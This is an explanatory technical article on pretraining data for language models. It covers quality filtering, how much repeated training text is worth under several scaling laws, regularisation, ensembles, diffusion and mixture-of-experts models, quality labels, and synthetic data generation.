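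A similar pattern appears with DCLM-Baseline. In hankcs's *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, the team behind TxT360, a rival dataset, reported results for 8-billion-parameter models after about 800 billion tokens. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored about 36% on MMLU, while the one trained on TxT360 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the two did about equally well on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. DCLM-Baseline's classifier, which learned from instructions and simple explanations, may select text that prepares models especially well for exam questions. The dataset's Hugging Face page describes it as a research baseline and warns against using it for production models or for code and mathematics.

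Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. Su and colleagues point out that FineWeb contains more MMLU questions than DCLM-Baseline but gives lower MMLU scores, and that DCLM's score went up when its developers removed the leaked questions.

Patel and Han's results also depend on the choice of test. In their experiment, models trained on the Pile, a dataset with 22 sources including medical papers, court opinions and code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This did not surprise them, because OLMES consists of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and court opinions and code may not help much with those. On a test of programming or law, the Pile might have come out ahead.

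Filtering looks less favourable when judged by loss on unseen text, which is harder to tune for. Mohri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Saada and others, who found that a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering loss, even on text that people consider high-quality. They also cite a 2021 paper by Leo Gao, who found that very strict filtering can make models worse. Gao suspected this was an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

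Sorting text into categories can make developers less dependent on a single quality score. *Organize the Web* (2025) uses a small classifier, trained on labels from a large Llama model, to assign each page a topic and a format, such as a tutorial or a news article. A developer can then decide how much medicine, law or fiction to include, and apply a quality filter within each category so that poems are compared only with other poems.

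## How often can good text be repeated?

A developer who used only text filtered as strictly as DCLM-Baseline would have to train on that dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens about 22 times to reach the 82 trillion needed for a compute-optimal full step. Until 2023, most developers of large models trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against ever reusing it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much less a model gains from repeated text than from new text.

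"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) reports on more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on parts of a filtered web dataset called C4. The number of epochs, or passes through the data, ranged from 1 to 1,500. One set of runs held compute constant and changed only the amount of distinct text. In that set, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion fresh tokens, while another of the same size went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant drop up to about four epochs. After that the results got steadily worse, and in runs with 44 epochs the loss began to rise partway through training.

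### How repeated text loses value

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each reading of a text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the readings gives, to a close approximation:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens. R is the number of repeats after the first reading, so four epochs means R = 3. D' is the number of effective tokens, which is the amount of fresh text that would help as much as the repeated text. It replaces D in the scaling law. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* to 182 of their runs and got 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last.

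When R is small, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), as if every token were new. After 15 repeats, the repeated tokens have been worth on average about 63% as much as fresh ones. With endless repetition the exponential term disappears and D' stops at U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the distinct text. For the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline this works out as follows:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
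|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 4 | 15 trillion | 14 trillion |
| 8 | 30 trillion | 25 trillion |
| 16 | 61 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 40 | 152 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 62 trillion |

So no amount of repetition would make this selection worth 82 trillion fresh tokens. The looser RefinedWeb-style rules keep 13% of the same pool, or about 31 trillion tokens, and three epochs of those are worth about 90 trillion fresh tokens. To reach the equivalent of 82 trillion within four epochs, a developer would need about 22 trillion distinct tokens.

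Program code can stretch the supply a little further. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code, and its scores on language tasks did not fall. They suggest doubling the data by adding code and then training on all of it four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens. But there are only a few trillion tokens of public code, so adding it could roughly double DCLM-Baseline but would increase a larger selection by a much smaller proportion.

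These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the range it was fitted on. The largest model used to fit it had 9 billion parameters and processed at most 900 billion tokens, while a compute-optimal model for a full step would have 4.1 trillion parameters.

The ceiling also depends heavily on R*. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.75. When they refitted it to the runs from 2023, one version gave 38.7. DCLM-Baseline could be worth at most 33 trillion tokens with the lower value and 151 trillion with the higher one. Four epochs are worth about 13 trillion and 15 trillion respectively, so the advice about four epochs is much more reliable than the ceiling.

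### Does too much repetition do harm?

Falling short of 82 trillion effective tokens might not matter much. If a developer ran the full step on DCLM-Baseline alone, the 22 epochs would be equivalent to about 47 trillion fresh tokens. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, that shortfall would raise the loss by only 0.004, while the full step lowers it by 0.047. The 2023 formula also discounts parameters when a model is too large for its distinct text, which would add roughly another 0.01 to the loss. The developer would still get about 70% of the full step's reduction in loss.

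That calculation assumes extra epochs become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that goes through the same text too often overfits, meaning it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, but their formula cannot represent it, so they left most of the affected runs out of the fit. They expected better training settings to prevent it.

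Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count as fresh ones, but the loss also includes a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant from the experiments. The penalty grows with each repeat and with the size of the model relative to the distinct text. For runs with more than one epoch, the formula with this penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the older formula.

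With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model under the 2023 law has 950 million parameters and trains for seven epochs, while the best under the new law has 2.2 billion parameters and trains for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. They traced the disagreement to the 2023 paper's constants, which were derived from DeepMind's runs and fit the paper's own runs poorly. With corrected constants, the 2023 law also leads to larger models and fewer epochs.

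A full step on DCLM-Baseline would mean training a model with 4.1 trillion parameters for 22 epochs. The penalty would be about 0.5 with the P that Lovelace and colleagues found in their own runs, or 0.06 with the P they fitted to the runs from 2023. Either penalty would be larger than the gain of 0.047. With three epochs of the looser selection, the penalty would be at most 0.006, so on these figures only the looser selection could support a full step.

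But this extrapolation is even longer than the last, and its result depends heavily on which version of the law is used. A more elaborate version, with four constants, fits the small runs best and gives a penalty of about 0.3 even for the looser selection. It also predicts about three times as much damage as Muennighoff and colleagues measured in their 8.7-billion-parameter run, so it probably exaggerates the penalty at large scale.

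### Getting more from the same text

The standard remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a family of methods that make memorising harder. One method, weight decay, shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step, so the model tends to retain only patterns that keep appearing in the text. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced P by about 70%. The stronger decay made models slightly worse when they trained on each text only once, which may be why developers had settled on a low value while fresh text was plentiful.

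Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get if text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens from DCLM. With ordinary settings, the lowest loss they reached by varying the number of epochs and parameters was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay together with the other settings. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

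Next they tried ensembles, groups of models trained separately on the same text in a different order and from different random starting points. An ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its members' predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model picks up on different features of the text. The estimated limit on the loss, as both the number and the size of the models keep growing, was 3.17.

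Kim and colleagues express these gains as data efficiency, which is how many times more text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The ordinary method already includes repetition.

| Method | Best model actually trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, single model | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

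Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. The researchers therefore had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained one small model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth as much compute to run.

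They got a larger gain when they continued training an existing Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of this text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This result matters for developers who are short of a particular kind of text, although some of the gain came from changing other training settings.

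The efficiency gains held up as Kim and colleagues increased the text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest the gains would persist. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. If the measured gain of 3.75 times applied there, the dataset would be worth about 14 trillion distinct tokens used in the ordinary way, and about seven epochs of those would be worth 82 trillion.

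Compute is the obstacle to using the full recipe. The researchers' largest models had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline would have 27 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take more than twice the compute of a full step. The ensemble behind the figure of 3.75 had five such models, and the researchers' rule of thumb is to train ensemble members for twice as many epochs. Training five models of this size for sixteen epochs each would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 24 times the compute of a full step. Strong weight decay takes almost no extra compute, so a developer could use it immediately, but the rest of the recipe makes sense only when compute is far more plentiful than text.

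### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right, so every epoch repeats the same prediction tasks. When a masked diffusion model is trained, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens change each time, so one passage provides many different prediction tasks.

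*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. After one epoch, the diffusion models were much worse. But with 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model stopped improving after 50 epochs, at a loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving. The researchers fitted the 2023 formula to both kinds of model and found an R* of about 31 for the autoregressive models and about 500 for the diffusion models. The diffusion models could go through the same text about 100 times before repeats became clearly less useful than fresh text.

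*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with larger models. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 million distinct tokens, did as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion distinct tokens. The diffusion models eventually overfit, but much later than the autoregressive ones. Ni and colleagues also warn against relying on loss alone here, since a model's loss on new text can rise while its benchmark scores are still improving.

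How much of this is due to diffusion itself is disputed. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, ordinary settings | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
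| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, five times the usual weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout, another kind of regularisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. Hiding input tokens was enough to match diffusion, and both weight decay and dropout beat it. Ni and colleagues, however, report that adding noise to autoregressive models helps but does not close the gap with diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from hiding tokens or from using dropout in one part of the network. Where dropout is applied seems to matter, because Gao and colleagues got little from it in that part and a lot from it elsewhere. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used the usual low weight decay throughout, which puts autoregressive models at a disadvantage when text is repeated. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) adds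 that nobody has shown diffusion to be the best way of hiding information from a model.

The dispute may not matter for the largest runs. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for diffusion to overtake the ordinary method grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of distinct text. For 3.8 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 200 times the compute of a full step. With the compute of one full step, diffusion would be better only for a developer with fewer than about 320 billion distinct tokens. Diffusion looks more useful for a rare language or a specialised field than for a general model trained on the web.

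### Mixture-of-experts models tolerate less

The four-epoch figure comes from dense models, but most large models are now mixtures of experts. In September 2026, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* compared the two kinds, using models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to 8.5 billion in total. Repetition began to degrade the dense models slightly at about eight epochs, and the mixture-of-experts models at four. The mixture-of-experts models still outperformed the dense ones up to 16 epochs because they had performed better on fresh text, but at 32 they were clearly worse. The pattern was nearly the same for web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia.

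The damage depended on total rather than active parameters. A possible reason is that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, settles into stable assignments early. A tenth of the way through training, it already sent 60% of test tokens to the same main expert as at the previous check. By the end, it did so for more than 95%. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on the same small share of the text and has plenty of capacity to memorise it.

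Strong dropout helped a great deal. With enough of it, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 epochs, but no method made repeated text as good as fresh text. Weight decay made almost no difference, but the study tested it at no more than four times the usual strength, far below the values that worked for Kim and colleagues.

Repeating only a small, good source, as developers often do, can be safer than repeating everything. When academic papers made up a tenth of the training text and fresh web pages made up the rest, repeating the papers for even 32 epochs did much less damage. Mixing in web pages did not reduce the damage from repeating code, perhaps because code has less in common with them.

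### Why small trials mislead

Developers usually decide how much of each source to use by running small trials, then use the best mixture in the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, June 2026) showed why this often fails when good text is scarce.

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles and plans a run of 160 billion tokens. If the articles make up a tenth of the mixture, the full run goes through them 16 times. A trial with 10 billion tokens and the same mixture goes through them only once. The articles look better in the trial than they will in the full run, so the developer gives them too large a share of the mixture. The developer can fix this by shrinking the set of articles by the same factor as the run, to 62.5 million tokens, so that the trial also repeats them 16 times.

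Zhou and colleagues tested this with 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles and a much larger supply of web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary trial with a sixteenth of the tokens gave an estimate of the best share of web text that was off by 85 percentage points. A trial of the same size with matched repetition reduced the error to 10 points. For medical abstracts, the errors were 70 and 15 points.

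Matching made the single trial worse for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. It is also less useful to developers who can run several ordinary trials of increasing length, because they can extrapolate from those. Two such trials, using 19% of the full run's tokens, came within 9 points for the largest model. The main benefit of matching is that one short trial is often enough.

The same mismatch affects small-scale comparisons of filters. Strict filtering will look better than it would be at full scale unless researchers shrink the filtered selection along with the training run.

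## Does discarding poor text hold back larger models?

Strict filtering leaves too little text for a very large training run. A developer could relax the filter to get enough, but this would lower the average quality by adding the kind of pages that made small models worse. In 2026, several groups tested whether such pages also harm larger models and longer runs.

The idea that the right filter depends on compute comes from work on models that learn from images paired with text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that developers of these models discarded pairs below a quality threshold, which they chose without considering how long they would train. The public dataset LAION contains only 10% of the data its developers had collected. In an experiment summarised in *Scaling Laws for Data Quality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,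 the researchers had a pool of 128 million pairs and trained models on 640 million, counting repeats. That meant five passes through the whole pool, or 50 through the best tenth. Long before the fiftieth pass, the model would learn more from a mediocre pair it had never seen than from another repeat of a good one.

Goyal and colleagues sorted the pairs into pools by quality and fitted a scaling law that accounts for how useful each pool is at first and how quickly it loses value when repeated. Developers can use the law to predict which mixture of pools will work best for a given amount of compute. Loose filtering worked best when there was a lot of compute.

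### The lowest loss a dataset allows

Mohri and colleagues took this argument to its limit with language models and asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They judged each dataset by the lowest loss that anyone could reach with it:

L*(D) = the minimum of L(D, M, N) over all M and N

D is the dataset, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. The definition puts no limit on compute, but in practice the researchers varied M and N until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of computing time.

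They trained on the same 670-million-token sample they had used to measure how much text the five filters remove. The RefinedWeb-style rules left about 87 million tokens, and the full DCLM pipeline left about 14 million. Across all their experiments, they trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and tuned the weight decay to reduce the damage from repetition.

The score was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of educational text written by a model. If anything, this measure favours the filters, because all three sets are fairly clean English, while nearly three quarters of the raw sample fails the English test.

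The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute, but it did better than the filtered sets once the models were large enough. With 15 million parameters, it was still behind four of the five filtered sets after 100 billion training tokens and showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, it overtook all five if training continued long enough, and larger models did so earlier. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample reached the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37.

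The unfiltered sample and the looser selections still won when the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than the RefinedWeb-style rules had left. The larger set was meant to address the objection that the DCLM pipeline lost only because 14 million tokens is far too little text for any of these models. Text in other languages, which many people would not call poor, may explain some of the benefit but not all of it, because the unfiltered sample also beat the set made with the repetition rule alone, and that rule does not test for language.

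### Adding nonsense on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added text that was certainly bad. In one test, they made up 10,000 words, each three to eight random letters long, and filled documents with them. In another, they took extra web pages and shuffled the words on each page. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text.

The smallest model got worse in both tests. In the 330-million-parameter model, shuffled text lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, except in the most extreme case, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. Random letters did not help in the same way, but they did less harm to larger models.

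Shuffled text is useful because it still shows which words occur together. From a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris", a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected. The researchers think shuffled pages confuse small models more than random letters do because the shuffled pages look more like real text.

The only lasting harm from training with shuffled pages was that the model was worse at predicting the first token of an ordinary document, because there is no earlier text to indicate which kind of document it is. The researchers do not expect larger models to overcome this, but it matters little in a text of normal length.

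False statements are more dangerous than nonsense because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it. To estimate how common such errors are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four subjects of the MMLU exam and had GPT-5 mini classify them. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages per question supported the correct answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search manageable, so this is weak evidence about popular myths or political rumours.

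### Why a large model can tolerate poor text

Mohri and colleagues offer two simple mathematical models of these results. The first is a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. Its rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. If the inputs of the tasks do not overlap, the lowest possible error is:

error = noise + the sum of s² over all patterns beyond the r strongest

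Here s is the strength of a pattern, which depends partly on how often it occurs in the data. Suppose three patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1. A model of rank 1 learns only the strongest and has an extra error of 4 + 1 = 5. At rank 2 the extra error is 1, and at rank 3 it is zero. If the strongest pattern comes from spam, the smallest model uses all its capacity on spam, while the largest can learn all three patterns. This explains why large models can tolerate poor text, but not why they gain from it.

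The second model treats a prediction as a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of those examples that give the right answer, c the share of right examples that a filter keeps, and w the share of wrong ones it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss by:

gain = −log(p + (1 − p) × w / c)

A filter helps only if it removes wrong examples at a higher rate than right ones. If it removes both at the same rate, the gain is zero, and a very strict filter can do harm by discarding nearly all the right examples. Filtering also helps little when most examples are already right. In medical genetics, the subject with the most contradicting pages, about 92% of the pages that took a side were right, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss on the answer by only 0.08.

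### When would the whole crawl win?

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger ones, testing unfiltered text only against text filtered with the RefinedWeb-style rules. As the sample grew, it took much more training for the unfiltered text to produce the better model. With 1 billion parameters, it took one epoch on 670 million tokens, about three on 2 billion and about ten on 10 billion, so a sample 15 times larger required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs, and with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text never produced the better model on the largest sample.

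The researchers extended these results to the full pool twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four epochs. With either assumption, they predict that the unfiltered 240 trillion tokens will beat the RefinedWeb-style selection at around 10³⁰ FLOP. By the usual compute formula, four epochs at that budget would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while the 600-to-1 ratio would mean 17 trillion parameters and about 42 epochs.

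This is 500 times the compute of a full step beyond GPT-4, and 2,000 times the researchers' figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current runs. It is also ten times the 10²⁹ FLOP in a forecast they cite for 2030. On these figures, filtering was worthwhile for every model released so far and will be for some years.

The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Duplicates are a particular problem because they make up a much larger share of the full pool than of the samples. The researchers doubt that this would change their general conclusion. They left out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data and post-training, and their pool predates 2023, so it contains little AI-written text.

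The forecast also compares only two options, RefinedWeb-style filtering and no filtering. A filter of intermediate strictness could be better than both, even at 10³⁰ FLOP. How quickly to loosen a filter as training runs grow is a more immediate question for developers than when to abandon it.

### Looser filters for longer runs

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs, on models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The researchers mixed a small amount of selected text, which they repeated, with a large supply of ordinary text, which they did not. The models could go through the selected text 15 to 20 times before further repetition hurt performance, because the rest of the mixture was always new.

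To test filters, they ranked web pages with DCLM's classifier and compared selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 20%. The top 5% gave the lowest loss in runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, but the top 10% was better in longer runs. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 for the top 10% and 2.80 for the top 1%.

The top 1% held only 26 million tokens, so a run of 30 billion tokens that drew a tenth of its text from this slice would repeat it about 115 times. It is surprising that the top 1% did worse, because Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the same text that DCLM's developers had used to train the classifier to recognize good text. The top 1% should resemble that text more closely than any other selection.

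A commercial developer found the same trend in larger models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size and ran trials that trained models on only the top few. It shrank the text in proportion to the length of each trial to keep the amount of repetition realistic. The best choice was the top three tiers in the smallest trial and the top six in the largest. Since the real run would be much longer, the company kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens, based on judgment rather than measurement.

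The 45% applies only to text that had already passed other filters. Reflection AI started with 101 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, filtering rules reduced this to 15 trillion, and keeping only nine tiers left 6.7 trillion. That is 6.6% of the original, about the same as the 7% of English text that DCLM's pipeline keeps. With code, scientific documents and other sources, the company still had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, more than three times as many as DCLM-Baseline.

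By the usual formula, Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute. If the best filter keeps getting looser as scale increases, a full step would need a considerably looser filter than Beam's.

### Labelling poor text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the poorer documents and label their quality. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from NVIDIA in which a language model grades documents for writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision. The developer puts the overall grade, from "low" to "high", at the start of each document before training. Users of the finished model can then put a grade in front of a prompt to ask for text of that standard.

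They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on about 106 billion tokens, and labelled only some of the mathematics and code. The labels raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1% to 48.7%. In another experiment, a model trained with labels scored 46.8% with no grade in the prompt, the same as an ordinary model, and 53.1% with the best grade in the prompt. It had apparently learned to distinguish good text from poor text. A label also supplies the information missing from the shuffled-word experiment, where a model could not recognise the kind of document from its first token.

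Cui and colleagues also tested whether deleting the poorer text would have worked as well. They continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model for up to eight epochs on the top one, two or three grades of a collection of mathematical text. Including lower grades gave better results throughout. When the model trained on only the top grade, its scores on two mathematics tests began to fall beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

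That threshold applies to this collection, which has only about 6 billion tokens across all grades. A larger collection would last longer. The test did not include the two lowest grades, so it supports moderate over strict filtering but does not show whether the worst text is worth keeping. All three versions also had labels, and the lower grades might have helped less without them.

### When does strict filtering still win?

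Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, reached the opposite conclusion for German. They started from 496 million German web pages and kept the 5% that were coherent, informative and educational, which contained 28 billion tokens. They trained one model with 350 million parameters on this text 3.6 times over, and another of the same size on 100 billion tokens of random German pages without repetition. The first averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks and the second 34.4%.

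The lead grew slightly, to 5.1 points, with 1 billion parameters. It persisted when the researchers trained the smaller models for twice as long, so that one model went through the selected text for 7.2 epochs while the other kept getting new pages. Starting with random pages and switching to the selected text halfway worked less well than using the selected text throughout.

Strict filtering was not enough by itself, however. Training for 4.8 epochs on a different German selection of 21 billion tokens gave worse results than training on random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that the selection's developers used to judge quality.

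The size of the data pool does more than model size to explain why these results differ from those of Mohri and colleagues, who saw unfiltered text outperform filtered text from 330 million parameters upwards. The German pool holds roughly 390 billion tokens, so even the longest run could not have gone through it once. With a pool of 10 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about ten passes through the data before unfiltered text did better, and the German runs ended long before any such point.

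The amount of text a filter keeps also matters. In the simplest law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, the harm from repetition grows with the number of repeats and with parameters per distinct token. Multiplying epochs by parameters per distinct token therefore gives a rough measure of how much the repetition caused by a filter harms a training run.

| Training run | Epochs | Parameters per distinct token | Strain | Outcome |
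|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 1 billion parameters, 28 billion selected tokens | 7.2 | 0.04 | 0.26 | Still improving with repetition |
| Mathematics, 7.5 billion parameters, top grade only | 8 | over 1.2 | over 10 | Looser filter wins |
| RefinedWeb-style selection from 10 billion raw tokens, 1 billion parameters | 77 | 0.8 | about 60 | Unfiltered text draws level |
| Full step, 31 trillion tokens from the RefinedWeb-style rules | 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.35 | Not tried |
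| Full step, DCLM-Baseline | 22 | 1.1 | 23 | Not tried |

A full step on DCLM-Baseline looks more like the mathematics test than the German study, while a full step on the looser selection strains the text about as little as the German runs did. This measure doesn't account for text quality, and it comes from dense models, whereas mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, small models trained for one epoch on unfiltered text beat those trained for 32 epochs on DCLM-Baseline, though a filter of intermediate strictness would probably have worked better still.

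The choice of test also explains part of the difference in results. Aynetdinov and colleagues used benchmarks, mostly of school knowledge and common sense, and one of their filters selects educational text. Saada and others had already found that quality filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. But the choice of test doesn't explain the whole difference, because Cui and colleagues also used benchmarks and found that the strictest filter was the worst.

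### What a small usable fraction means for later models

Standard filters keep only a few percent of the web because that worked best in experiments on small models with plenty of text to choose from. The rest is not necessarily useless. The strain in the table is proportional to compute divided by the square of the amount of distinct text, so a developer who uses a hundred times more compute needs ten times as much distinct text to keep the strain constant. If the pool stays the same, a filter that kept 3% of it would have to keep 30%.

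Beam's figures suggest that there may be enough text for one full step. If Reflection AI had skipped the final stage, in which classifiers remove low-scoring pages, it would have had roughly 23 trillion distinct tokens instead of 13.7 trillion. By the 2023 repetition formula, that is just enough for a compute-optimal full step with four epochs. A second full step would again need ten times as much text. Looser filtering could not supply that, because Beam's whole pool of English and technical pages had only 53 trillion tokens after near-duplicates were removed.

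Because the fraction is small, better selection will probably help large models less than small ones, as Patel and Han expected. But a company that has to keep most of its pool can still train on the better pages more often. Reflection AI did this with its nine tiers, repeating the best text about twice, and needed roughly 10% less compute than if it had sampled all nine equally.

It is harder to judge how much the poorer pages add to a model's abilities, because Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, and the few benchmarks they used contain easy questions about science and everyday life. Lower loss on ordinary web text might bring little improvement in mathematics or programming, where a developer would rather have more good examples than more web pages of any kind.

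## Can models write the missing text?

A developer who runs short of good training text can have a model write more. Optimists in 2023 and 2024 expected this to make up for the limited supply of human text. Experiments since then show that synthetic text helps, but how much depends on how the developer produces it and how much human text they mix in.

### How developers make synthetic text

The most common method is to rewrite existing web pages. A developer gives each page to a fairly small model with an instruction to rewrite it in a particular format. A page about why bread rises might become an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, a table of ingredients or a maths problem about quantities of flour. The developer then discards broken outputs and trains a new model on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary pages.

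*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data company DatologyAI, reports that rephrasing became popular after WRAP, a 2024 project that made pretraining more than three times faster. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses five instructions to turn text into varied questions and answers, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style version, a textbook-style passage or a list of facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA rewrote two trillion tokens this way. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, also used rephrasing.

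A model can also write new text from a short prompt. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, picked random keywords from Common Crawl and had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters about them, with definitions, examples and exercises. The keywords keep the topics varied, but the facts come from the model itself, so its mistakes end up in the training text.

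Another method is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger one. *BeyondWeb* traces its use in pretraining to TinyStories, a set of simple stories sufficient to train very small models from scratch. Microsoft's Phi models, with under 2 billion parameters, then learned from a mix of synthetic and web text and beat models up to ten times their size. A developer who runs the stronger model can also train the student on the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

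*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a more elaborate form of rewriting. The developer trains a model until its loss on a reference text stops falling, then trains the generator to write clear, faithful versions of the source pages that help the model learn what it hasn't yet learned. The model continues training on the new text, and the cycle repeats.

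### Where can new information come from?

A standard objection to using model-written text rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It implies that processing a text cannot add information about the world to it. If a model learned from a set of texts and then writes without any other input, its writing can contain only information that was already in those texts.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't settle whether models can write the missing text. No model learns everything in its training text, and rewriting can make the same information easier to learn. New information can also come from outside the model, as when it rewrites a page that it never saw in training, or saw once and mostly forgot.

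For programs and mathematical proofs, the new information can come from an automatic check. The developer has a model attempt a task many times, runs the tests or the proof checker, and keeps only the attempts that pass. If a share p of the attempts is right, each one kept carries this much information that the model did not have:

information = log₂(1 / p) bits

When a model succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts, checking adds 6.6 bits of information per kept attempt, compared with 0.15 bits when it succeeds in 9 of 10. Checking adds most on tasks the model only occasionally gets right, and nothing on tasks it never gets right, because there are no correct attempts to keep. Developers use the same checks in reinforcement learning. For a historical essay, they can have a model or a person pick the best of many attempts, but the quality of the new information then depends on how well the judge chooses.

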